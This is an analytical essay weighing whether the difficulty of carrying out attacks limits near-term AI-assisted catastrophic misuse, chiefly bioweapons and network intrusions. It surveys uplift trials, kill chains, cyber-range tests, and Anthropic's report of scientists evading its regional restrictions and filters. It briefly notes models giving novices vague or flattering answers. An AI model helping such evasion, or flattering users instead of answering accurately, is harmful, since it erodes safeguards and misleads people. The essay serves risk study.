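# Does the number and length of the steps in an attack limit near-term catastrophic misuse of AI?

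## What execution friction is and what it might limit

Execution friction is the time, skill, materials and coordination needed to carry out a plan to cause harm, along with the risk of failure or discovery. It comes up in debates about AI because a language model can answer a dangerous technical question in seconds, but the person who asked still has most of the work to do. Some analysts think this work will keep an AI-assisted catastrophe unlikely for the next year or two. Others think AI is already shortening the work, or that the work never held back skilled attackers.

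The disagreement matters because AI might supply capability that extremists lack. Klempner (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, an essay for a research network on extremism and technology, that this lack has constrained mass-casualty attacks more than any lack of motivation. If that is right, a tool that supplies capability could remove the main constraint. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large international group of researchers, that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help untrained people make weapons. The researchers also consider the effect on real-world risk substantially uncertain, partly because making a weapon takes equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures as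 well as information.

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or society-wide damage. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse, in the sense used here, as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. Writers set different thresholds for "catastrophic", in deaths or dollars, so an estimate means little without its threshold. Near-term means within the next one to two years, including any preparation the attack still needs.

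### The kinds of friction

There are six kinds of execution friction, and AI may not affect them all equally. The simplest is elapsed time. Some steps, such as waiting for a delivery, take just as long no matter who performs them or how good their advice is. Another is skill, meaning what the attacker must know how to do. Part of skill is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by doing, such as recognising by eye that a laboratory procedure is going wrong. Bengio and colleagues think AI systems can now provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, helped by models that respond to images and video, although this once seemed to be the part of skill that a text-producing machine could not supply.

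Materials include equipment, supplies, money and physical access, and a model's answer may do very little to provide them. Anderljung and Hazell point out that many misuses of AI cause harm only when combined with capabilities unrelated to AI. For example, an influence campaign on social media needs accounts that look authentic, however good its text is. Much of the export control that supports the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts access to chemicals and leaves information about them largely unrestricted.

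Coordination is the work of finding other people, trusting them and keeping them working together. Failure is the chance that a step goes wrong. Discovery is the chance that somebody notices, whether the police, a supplier, a colleague or a network's defenders.

An attacker can often reduce one kind of friction only by accepting more of another. Someone who lacks a skill can recruit a person who has it, but then the two must coordinate, and the authorities might intercept their conversation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI changes this trade-off. A human mentor can adapt advice to a pupil's problem but creates a risk of detection, whereas an AI system offers adaptable advice to someone working alone. A single tool might therefore lower skill, coordination and discovery friction together while leaving materials friction unchanged. The paper also raises the possibility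 that autonomous systems with access to purchasing platforms, robots and networked infrastructure will narrow the gap between planning an attack and carrying it out. This is conjecture, and it is unclear how much of it could happen within two years.

### Stages, and why nobody can simply count them

An attack chain is the sequence of steps that an attacker must complete to reach their goal. The metaphor comes from US military doctrine, which divides targeting an enemy into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and calls the sequence a chain because a deficiency at any point interrupts the whole process.

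Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2020), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper that the defence company Lockheed Martin first issued in 2011, carried the idea over to computer intrusions. Their "kill chain" has seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, in which the intruder chooses and studies a target
2. weaponization, the preparation of a malicious file
3. delivery of that file to the target
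4. exploitation, when the intruder's code first runs
5. installation of a lasting foothold
6. command and control, a channel back to the intruder
7. actions on objectives, the theft or damage that was the purpose all along

Writing for defenders, Hutchins and colleagues concluded that an intruder has no inherent advantage, because the intruder has to get through every stage and the defender has to block only one. This is close to the argument that friction limits catastrophe. Their paper, however, is about well-resourced groups that attempt intrusion after intrusion and adjust each time to what stopped them. Blocking one stage ends such a group's current attempt, but whether it ends the campaign depends on the resources the next attempt would take and on whether the defenders have learned anything from the last one.

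The most widely used alternative, MITRE ATT&CK, is a catalogue of intruders' behaviour that the non-profit research organisation MITRE began in 2013. It describes behaviour at several levels: a tactic is the reason for an action, a technique is how the intruder achieves that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific description of how. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, ATT&CK describes behaviour in more detail than the kill chain does, and its tactics have no fixed order and need not all occur in one intrusion.

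The kill chain divides a network attack into seven steps. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks, but an intruder uses only some of these, so none of the figures is the length of an attack. The figures also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record the split of one tactic into two, which lengthened the list without making intrusions harder.

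Evaluators face the same choice when they build tests. *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring method from Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. The method separates "atomic" tasks, each a single focused problem, from whole operations that can take an expert weeks or months. Evaluators must judge what counts as a single problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave participants laboratory tasks and divided four of them into 22 monitored steps to track partial progress, so the same work could fairly be counted as four steps or 22.

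So "the attack has thirty steps" is a weak premise until somebody says who drew the lines. Anyone who splits a step in two must also make each half easier than the whole, or the attack will look safer on paper with no change in the world. An approach that depends less on the count is to look for the steps where the difficulty is concentrated. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, did this at Google DeepMind. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, settled on seven representative attack chains, and used breach records and experts' cost estimates to find the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that present an attacker with significant hurdles. A chain with many trivial steps and one bottleneck is about as hard as the bottleneck. If AI removes that one, the number of remaining steps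 offers little comfort. (The team concedes that putting numbers on these costs is subjective and depends on context.)

### Three different claims

"Friction limits the risk" can mean that friction makes an attack impossible for some people, that it slows the attack, or that it makes the attack less likely to succeed. Writers shift between these meanings, but evidence for one often isn't evidence for another.

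Part of the confusion is that a single obstacle can have all three effects on different people. For example, one person might never acquire a particular laboratory skill, a science graduate might acquire it after some months of practice, and an experienced researcher might already have it but still fail in a fraction of attempts. Whether the skill "is a barrier" therefore depends on the person.

The cost measures that Rodriguez and colleagues propose match the distinction fairly well. They include the level of capability an attacker needs, the time to completion, the success rate, and how easily an attacker can repeat the work against many targets. Rodriguez and colleagues also separate capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which increases the speed and scale of attacks. A model could give professional criminals a great deal of throughput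 uplift without making anyone newly capable of a catastrophic attack. Bengio and colleagues describe the same kind of unsettled debate in biology and chemistry, over whether AI mainly makes people with existing expertise more efficient or mainly enables people with little prior knowledge.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* also distinguishes how often people attempt attacks from how often those attempts succeed. Friction can reduce either. Someone who expects to fail may never try, and so would not appear in any record of failed plots. A tool that only makes an attack look feasible could therefore increase the number of attempts without making each one more likely to succeed.

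The claim that friction excludes people implies the strongest limit of the three over one to two years, where it holds. Even a barrier that several years of training would remove can stop someone from finishing an attack by 2028. However, the claim does not apply to people who already have the skills and access, and the exclusion lasts only as long as the barrier does. If the barrier is a lack of knowledge, improving models could remove it within the same two years.

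Delay keeps an attack out of a given period only if it pushes the finish past the period's end. If attacks would otherwise finish at an even rate over two years, an obstacle that adds a month to each would push only those due in the last month past the end, about one in twenty-four. An obstacle that adds three years would push all of them past it. The time an attack takes therefore matters relative to the length of the period, and the slowness of a process that takes weeks offers almost no protection. Delay can still help indirectly, because longer preparation gives other people more time to notice it and defenders more time to fix the weaknesses the attacker was counting on.

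A lower chance of success reduces the expected harm over any period, but by how much depends on whether the attacker can try again. An intruder whose failed attempt goes unnoticed can try another target the same afternoon, while someone who is arrested or injured after failing probably gets no second attempt. Two attacks with the same odds per attempt can therefore carry very different risks over two years, and much of the difference comes from whether failed attempts are discovered.

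### How trials and cyber ranges measure AI's effect

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the internet or other ordinary resources alone. A correct answer from a model therefore adds little if a search engine would have produced it too. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the marginal advantage that a determined user gains over openly available documents, search engines and common software. The word "determined" matters because a study of typical users may miss what the most committed attacker could get from a model.

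A randomized trial measures uplift by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ on average only in their access to AI. Researchers compare the groups' success rates, often as a risk ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the other's. Laws and treaties restrict direct tests of weapons work, so such studies use harmless tasks that demand similar skills. Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 novices in a wet lab, a laboratory for hands-on work with biological or chemical materials. A novice has little or no training in the task studied but may have related education; most of these participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. One group had the internet without AI, the other had the internet plus leading models, and assessors judged the results without knowing who belonged to which group. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and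 eight weeks, so the trial could measure skill and failure, but not the difficulty of obtaining equipment or staying unnoticed. It would also count a person who needed twelve weeks as having failed.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a government test of a model from the company Anthropic, describes one that represents a corporate network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Evaluators give the model access to the network and a fixed amount of computation, run it several times, and count how many steps it completes in each attempt and how often it reaches the end. This measures what the model can do by itself, without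 a human comparison group, so it does not measure uplift in the strict sense. The range also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the test barely covers discovery, the friction that most often stops a second attempt.

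## The case that friction keeps near-term risk low

Most people who think friction limits the risk focus on biological weapons, because an attacker has to do physical work that a language model cannot do. Scholars of past weapons programmes developed much of the argument before language models existed, to explain why well-funded states so often got poor results. Later writers added a claim about what AI does and does not supply.

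### Why written instructions transfer poorly

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that biological weapons are slow and expensive to develop and that programmes rarely achieve as much as one would expect from their budgets. The book draws on archives and on interviews with former US and Soviet weapons scientists, and compares five programmes: the large US and Soviet ones, the smaller covert ones in Iraq and South Africa, and that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

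She mainly argues against the belief that a document contains everything a reader needs to repeat the work it describes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, gives one of her examples. A team spent ten years preparing and another four carrying out a virus experiment that set off a public argument about whether terrorists could copy it. The published article was eight pages long, too short to hold what the team had learned in those fourteen years.

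Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides this tacit knowledge into two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but in practice they notice it and pass it on only when they work together. The second kind depends on unconscious habit or is too complicated to explain in words, and takes long collaboration to transfer. She argues similarly that buying a machine does not make an untrained user competent, because its makers' skill does not come with it.

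The best evidence for this comes from the United States and the Soviet Union, which met long delays, extra costs and repeated failures when they transferred development or production between sites or teams. The receiving teams belonged to the same programme and presumably had its documents, so a lack of written information is unlikely to explain these problems. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) goes further and concludes that even information and expertise together do not guarantee success. Management matters too. According to Eden and colleagues, secrecy and political interference led Soviet staff to concentrate on correct procedure and even to fake results, while poor coordination and repeated reorganisation weakened the US programme.

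Kathleen Vogel, a close collaborator, had made a related argument in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), criticising security analysts for attending to technical factors and ignoring the social setting in which people use a technique. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits her with identifying the role of tacit knowledge. He also recalls that in 2008 a US commission predicted an attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred. One missed forecast proves little, but the commission had inferred imminent danger from simpler techniques and available organisms, and Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reject that inference.

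The history is better evidence of delay and waste than of exclusion. For all its inefficiency, the Soviet programme produced hundreds of tons of one agent. If friction ever kept anyone out entirely, it was among the smaller programmes, and the book has only three of those. A lone attacker would avoid the failures of management but would also have no experienced colleague to learn from. Whether a model could stand in for that colleague was not a live question in 2014. The know-how that people can put into words seems the likeliest part for a model to supply. (As for the hands-on part, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that beginners can learn the basic skills within weeks.)

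### Information is an early step

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) applied this reasoning to AI in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed the public evidence and described an attack chain from malicious intention to release into the world. Researchers had mostly tested whether language models help people gather information and plan, which are early steps in the chain. Better information and planning would raise the chance of a successful attack only if the attacker could also complete the physical stages, and Peppin and colleagues found no empirical study that connected the early steps to the physical ones.

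Four studies have tested whether language models help people gather information and plan an attack. In the earliest, a handful of students without scientific training used language models to plan one, but no group worked with the internet alone, so the study could not measure uplift, the help a model gives beyond what the internet provides. OpenAI ran a larger study with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 undergraduates, and found no statistically significant uplift. A RAND study had the same result. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from one of its models but gave too little detail to judge its significance.

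Peppin and colleagues concluded from this that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Samples of this size can easily miss a moderate effect, so they support that conclusion only weakly. Their point about the rest of the chain is based instead on the difficulty of getting equipment, materials and laboratory training, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They also judged specialised biological design tools to be unreliable and useful mainly to states and other sophisticated users. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat" and warned readers not to take this as a dismissal.

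Newer evidence weakens the part of their case that concerns information. *How to Solve AI Biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that by April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its assessment and concluded that its models were approaching "high risk", a level at which they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. That spring, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test that the non-profit SecureBio designed to measure hands-on knowledge. Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, suspects that people call such knowledge tacit because nobody can hold all the scattered facts in mind without years of experience. If he is right, some of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counted as tacit knowledge is actually information.

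The evidence so far better supports the claim about the later stages. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic had experts try to misuse newer models, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices with vague or flattering answers. In the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were not significantly more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with only the internet. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and companies have since become less confident. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released a model a few weeks later and said it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift.

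### The delay between a capability and its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, supply a more general reason to expect delay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from 2025. They separate the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects of AI to arrive over decades. (The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the speed limits.)

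Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference that AI-assisted attacks will also take decades to arrive. In their 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Criminals can start using a model the day they get access to it, without first having to retrain staff and satisfy regulators as a firm does.

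Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model to limit misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they expect spam filters, browser protections and staff training to stop more fraud than the model's refusals will. In biology, they point out that an attacker who has the information must still buy materials, get access to specialised equipment and apply tacit know-how. They want governments to make those steps harder now by screening orders better and tracking dangerous materials more closely. On this view, societies create some of the friction themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the government's record on this underwhelming, a criticism that anyone citing them as reassurance about the next two years leaves out.

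They are more optimistic about computer networks. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. These tools were free to everyone, and they helped defenders more than attackers. But they concede that early internet attacks briefly upset the balance between attackers and defenders, that AI could do so again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk. A disruption that subsided after two years would be consistent with their long-run view, even though it would last the entire near term.

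The original essay's point about practice does seem to apply to attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI becomes reliable at a real-world task through repeated practice, which is slow when mistakes have serious consequences and simulation is poor. Self-driving cars, for example, took more than two decades to develop. Someone planning a rare physical attack has the same difficulty, since each rehearsal costs money and might attract attention. The difficulty doesn't apply to an intruder who can rehearse on a copy of a network.

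### What scientists said in 2026

After several AI leaders publicly warned about their own technology, *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review, September 2026), the Japanese edition of an article by Jessica Hamzelou, reported that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient. Its summary, however, calls the safeguards incomplete and stronger preparation urgent.

Scientists who explain their reasoning at length tend to claim less. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina and her colleague Claire Dillavou wrote *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026) after Anthropic published five cases in which people used its models for work relevant to biological weapons. Anthropic had detected the activity and banned the accounts. In Jetelina's view, the users had only acquired knowledge faster, and somebody would still have had to do the laboratory work, which she expects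 to remain necessary for the foreseeable future. But she stops short of calling the barriers adequate, and lists as unanswered how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is laboratory skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* argues that each step of biological work requires dozens of small judgements that people learn by repetition, and that difficulties at one step interact with those at others. A beginner whose work fails might not find out why for weeks, if ever. A companion piece, *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, says that practitioners regard the threat as less imminent than the public debate suggests, and that advocacy groups have an incentive to stress the worst case. This may be true but is hard to check, because the piece also says that the people who understand the risk best are not the ones writing about it publicly.

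Attacks may instead be rare because few capable people want to carry one out. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them in this way. She also said that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether knowledge is the real barrier. Klempner could still be right that extremists lack capability more than motivation, since he is writing about people who already want to do harm. If very few people have both the skills and the motive, most of the danger from AI would come from giving skills to people who have the motive.

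### The argument in premises

Each of these writers supplies part of the argument. Its strongest version combines them:

1. An attacker must complete every stage of the attack chain, and getting information is only an early part of it.
2. The later stages require hands-on skill, materials, equipment and often teamwork, which written advice transfers poorly.
3. AI mainly supplies information and advice, and does not yet remove the obstacles in the later stages.
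4. Few people already have the skills and access to complete those stages, and very few of them want to cause mass harm.
5. None of this will change enough in the next one to two years to make an attack much more likely.
6. Therefore the probability of an AI-assisted catastrophe in that period is low.

An attacker must, by definition, complete every stage, and hardly anyone disputes that information comes early. The next three premises are empirical claims about past programmes, present AI systems and the number of potential attackers, and the fifth is a forecast.

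If AI supplies only information, and information is a small part of the work, then AI adds little to the existing risk. To conclude that the total risk is low, a supporter must also claim that few capable people have the motive, and the evidence for that is a short list of past attacks. The argument is also about biology. In a network attack, the written output can itself be the working tool, and the attacker may need no special materials, so the premise about the later stages is much weaker there. A supporter has to argue instead, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that defenders will benefit more than attackers.

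Some of the writers say what evidence would bear on their view. Peppin and colleagues ask for studies of the whole attack chain, under realistic conditions and with a proper comparison group. If novices with AI got through the physical stages much more often than novices with only the internet, that would contradict the claim that AI doesn't make those stages easier. Second Thoughts concedes that robotics and automated laboratories could reduce the competence an attacker needs. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks and the balance between offence and defence.

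Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote before this question arose, but her argument implies a test of whether inexperienced people can repeat complex work using documents and a model, without contact with anyone who has done it before. In her introduction to the reviews by Eden and colleagues, Lynn Eden similarly asked which skills and what quality of management a new gene-editing method would still require, and how often it would go wrong.

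None of these writers says how large an effect would change their mind. A supporter of the friction argument can therefore reclassify each new thing a model does well as information and keep treating whatever remains as the real barrier. This could happen with the virology test, whose designers meant it to measure the hands-on knowledge that models were supposed to lack.

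## The case that friction is a weak limit

Critics make two objections to the friction argument. Some say that the skill barrier is lower than it looks, and that practice and AI lower it further. Others say that friction never held back skilled people, so trials in which beginners fail measure the wrong group. Either objection could be right without the other. An AI system that was useless to beginners might still help a trained biologist, and beginners who could cross the skill barrier within a year would be a concern even if no trained biologist ever wanted to attack anyone.

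### Skills that take weeks and judgement that takes years

SecureBio, the non-profit that designed the virology test, has published a detailed attack on the skill barrier. Jia and colleagues, who wrote it, complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others had sorted such knowledge by the reason it is hard to pass on. Jia and colleagues think it matters more how long each skill takes to acquire, and whether a dangerous project requires it at all. They rank the skills accordingly:

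| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

People who think friction is a weak limit accept that expert judgement is a barrier for a novice, who would need years of practice and a mentor. But they think it is a mistake to treat the whole table as a single obstacle that is as hard to overcome as its last row.

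How much this matters depends on their further claim that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills. If so, inexperience delays an attacker by weeks or months, which prevents little over two years. If the project also needs skills that take years to learn, inexperience remains a barrier throughout that period. An outsider can't easily check the claim, because nobody should publish the details that would support it.

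Jia and colleagues offer evidence that basic laboratory skills are common. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer biological systems, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and equipment, and none had to hide what they were doing. The times in the table are also estimates by scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and nobody has measured them in a trial.

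The essay leaves the effect of AI to a sequel, but o3's high score on the virology test suggests how the argument might continue. The test covers troubleshooting, and the hardest kind takes people years to learn. A beginner might therefore learn the manual work by practice and get the judgement from a model, which would remove much more of the barrier than practice alone. This is still unproven, because the test's question writers had already noticed that something was wrong and described it, and a beginner may be unable to do either.

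### Whether words can carry know-how

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND Corporation paper, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that analysts should stop presuming that weapons work requires tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that on Brent and McKelvey's definition, knowledge stops being tacit once somebody has put it into words. They divide what others call tacit knowledge into separate capabilities, or "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a language model can put each of them into words.

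Brent and McKelvey support this with a case study and a test. The case study describes a Norwegian extremist who carried out an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training, but he taught himself demanding technical work from online sources and dealt with unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory procedures that worry biosecurity analysts. For the test, they talked with three models from 2024 about a laboratory task and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

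The case study shows that persistence and reading can replace formal training in at least one field. But Brent and McKelvey picked a man who succeeded, and people who tried something similar and gave up are much harder to find. His project wasn't biological either, so the comparison with the difficulty of biological work depends on Brent and McKelvey's judgement. He also had no AI, so if his case generalises, the barrier was lower than analysts thought even before language models existed. That would weaken the friction argument, but it would be little evidence of how much AI has changed the barrier.

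The conversations show that models could produce accurate instructions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a reader could do the work from the instructions, and no definition of "tacit" can settle that, because a person can read a perfect description of a skill and still lack it. But a reader can ask a model what went wrong and try again, which a published article doesn't allow. Today's best models are also well ahead of these three, so any gaps in their guidance are presumably smaller.

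### Learning the skills and finishing the project

Defenders of the friction argument reply that learning individual skills is not the same as completing a project. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs describes AI as the latest in a series of technologies, including DNA synthesis and gene editing, that people since the 1980s have said make expertise unnecessary. According to the article, access to technology was never the main obstacle. Building tacit knowledge and fitting the pieces of a project together were harder, as in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account.

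The best experimental support for this reply is that fewer than 7% of either group in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core sequence of tasks in eight weeks. That result is evidence against the view that a few weeks of practice are enough for a whole project. But it is compatible with SecureBio's table, which allows months just for carrying out procedures and recognising common failures. A year-long trial would distinguish better between the two views.

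I find the historical part of the reply less convincing.

 

Each earlier technology made particular techniques easier but gave little help with combining them. A user can ask a language model about any part of a project, including how the parts fit together, and can return with the next problem. Nobody knows whether the answers are good enough for a beginner to complete a project, but failed predictions about narrower tools are only weak evidence that they aren't.

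### Why novices may be the wrong group

The other objection is that skilled users should benefit from an improved model before novices do, because people who know a field ask better questions and are more likely to notice wrong answers. By the time novices begin to finish laboratory projects, people with partial training may have had the same help for a long time. Novice success is therefore a late warning sign for a company deciding when to tighten its safeguards.

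Past attackers were often better trained than the people in the trial, who had at most two weeks of hands-on laboratory experience. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo had graduate degrees, and US investigators attributed the 2001 letter attacks to a senior biodefence researcher. Brent and McKelvey say in the June 2025 preprint of their paper that existing benchmarks overlook the help AI can give to skilled people as well as to non-experts.

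Novices are easier to study than experts because they are roughly interchangeable. Experts vary much more, as one may have three years of laboratory work and another twenty. A crossover design would help with this. Each expert would do one task with the internet alone and a matched task with AI added, and half would do the AI task first. Comparing each person's two results would show how much time AI saves the people best placed to use it, or how many errors it prevents.

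The objection applies less to experts who can already carry out every stage of an attack. A model would mainly make them faster, and if they haven't attacked, something other than friction has stopped them. AI could make a larger difference to people who can do most of the work but are stuck on a particular part, such as a biologist trained in a neighbouring field.

### A model of who gets through

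*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple mathematical model to compare the biological risk from the many weak attackers with the risk from the few strong ones. Each attacker has a level of "power", meaning resources and ability. The number of attackers follows a power law, falling steeply as power rises but never quite reaching zero. An attacker must pass N independent steps, and the chance of passing each one follows an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest attackers to close to certainty for the strongest.

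If an attack has N steps and an attacker has chance s of passing each one, the chance of passing all of them is s^N. Multiplying that by the number of attackers at a given level of power gives their expected number of successes. Weak attackers outnumber strong ones, but each additional step reduces a weak attacker's chance of success proportionally more than a strong one's.

Adding steps to an attack can quickly make a strong attacker a likelier source of success than a large group of weak ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 weak attackers for every strong one, and that a weak attacker passes each step 20% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time. If an attack takes one step, the expected number of successes is 200 for the weak group and 0.9 for the strong attacker. With four steps the figures are 1.6 and 0.66, so the weak group is still the likelier source. With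 five they are 0.32 and 0.59, and the strong attacker becomes the likelier source.

Sandberg and Nelson conclude that the expected perpetrator of a biological event would be highly capable, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak attackers can quickly become the more likely source. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who succeeds. Sandberg and Nelson recommend making sure that the steps are difficult enough and hard to bypass.

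This gives some support to the critics of novice trials, since it suggests that most of the risk doesn't come from novices when the chain is long. But strong attackers dominate in the model only because the chain stops nearly everyone else, so the result assumes that friction works well against novices. If AI removed steps or made each one easier, novices would again be a major source of risk. In the five-step example, raising the weak attackers' chance of success per step from 20% to 30% gives them 2.4 expected successes, about four times the strong attacker's 0.59.

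The conclusion also assumes that an attack occurs, so it doesn't estimate how likely one is. The assumption that steps are independent is doubtful too, because someone who lacks the skill for one laboratory step will probably struggle with the next.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one late step in creating a new agent capable of global catastrophe is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. He says this step requires data about the outside world that neither better biotechnology nor AI would supply. If he is right, only well-resourced programmes that deliberately set out to cause harm could succeed, and help with the earlier steps would make little difference. His argument is theoretical, without empirical data to support it, and covers only the most extreme outcomes. An attack could meet a lower threshold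 for catastrophe without that step.

### Five cases from Anthropic

The most direct public evidence about skilled users is in Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which contains the five biology cases. The users were working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, and they got around the restrictions. Several had state support or links to state institutions, and one group proposed to do its work at a military research institute. Three of the cases involved research on pathogens, and two involved toxins that might also have medical uses.

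In one case, safety filters confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the assistance to be mainly clerical. In another, a much stronger model drafted a complete grant application for a user in about an hour. The filters let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from obtaining known weapons, which is a practical example of the problem with concentrating on novices.

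Anthropic also says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Even so, it describes the five cases as "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats" but of substantial research with both peaceful and harmful uses. It says this research is linked to states of concern and carried out by people who routinely evade its controls. One operator regained access within days of a ban.

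Anthropic could not establish the scientists' intent and does not assert that they meant harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company acted out of caution because missing a malicious user could have severe consequences. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar quoted in Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026), said that nobody could tell from the cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The scientists might have evaded the restrictions to keep their work secret, or because they wanted the best available tools for their careers. Koblentz also pointed out that military institutes study infectious diseases to protect their own troops.

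The cases show that capable scientists working on dangerous subjects want leading models and will go to some trouble to get them. They don't include a single confirmed example of a skilled person using a model to prepare mass harm. They are also a selection of notable cases. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. (In the report's network cases the harmful intent was much clearer.)

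### Whether skilled people want to cause mass harm

The friction side's main reply to the skilled-attacker argument is that skilled people rarely want to kill large numbers of strangers. Suppose that roughly one person in a million would kill that many people if able. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. The skilled group would then contribute more of the risk only if a skilled person were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as an unskilled one. That is a large ratio, but a long chain of steps can produce it, and five steps are enough with the invented odds used above.

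The calculation assumes that motive is equally common in both groups, which is doubtful. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral*, a study of bioterrorism, treats a group's intent as depending mostly on its ideology and its capability mostly on its organisation, but warns that intent and capability are not independent. A group's ideology can help or hinder it in acquiring particular skills. A group can also recruit the expertise it lacks, as Aum Shinrikyo did, so more scientists might take part in an attack than would attack on their own initiative.

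Some people who worry about AI reject the premise that motive is scarce. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity and weakness of past bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. This view makes AI's effect on novices more alarming, but it also implies that friction has worked until now, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that friction was never the limit.

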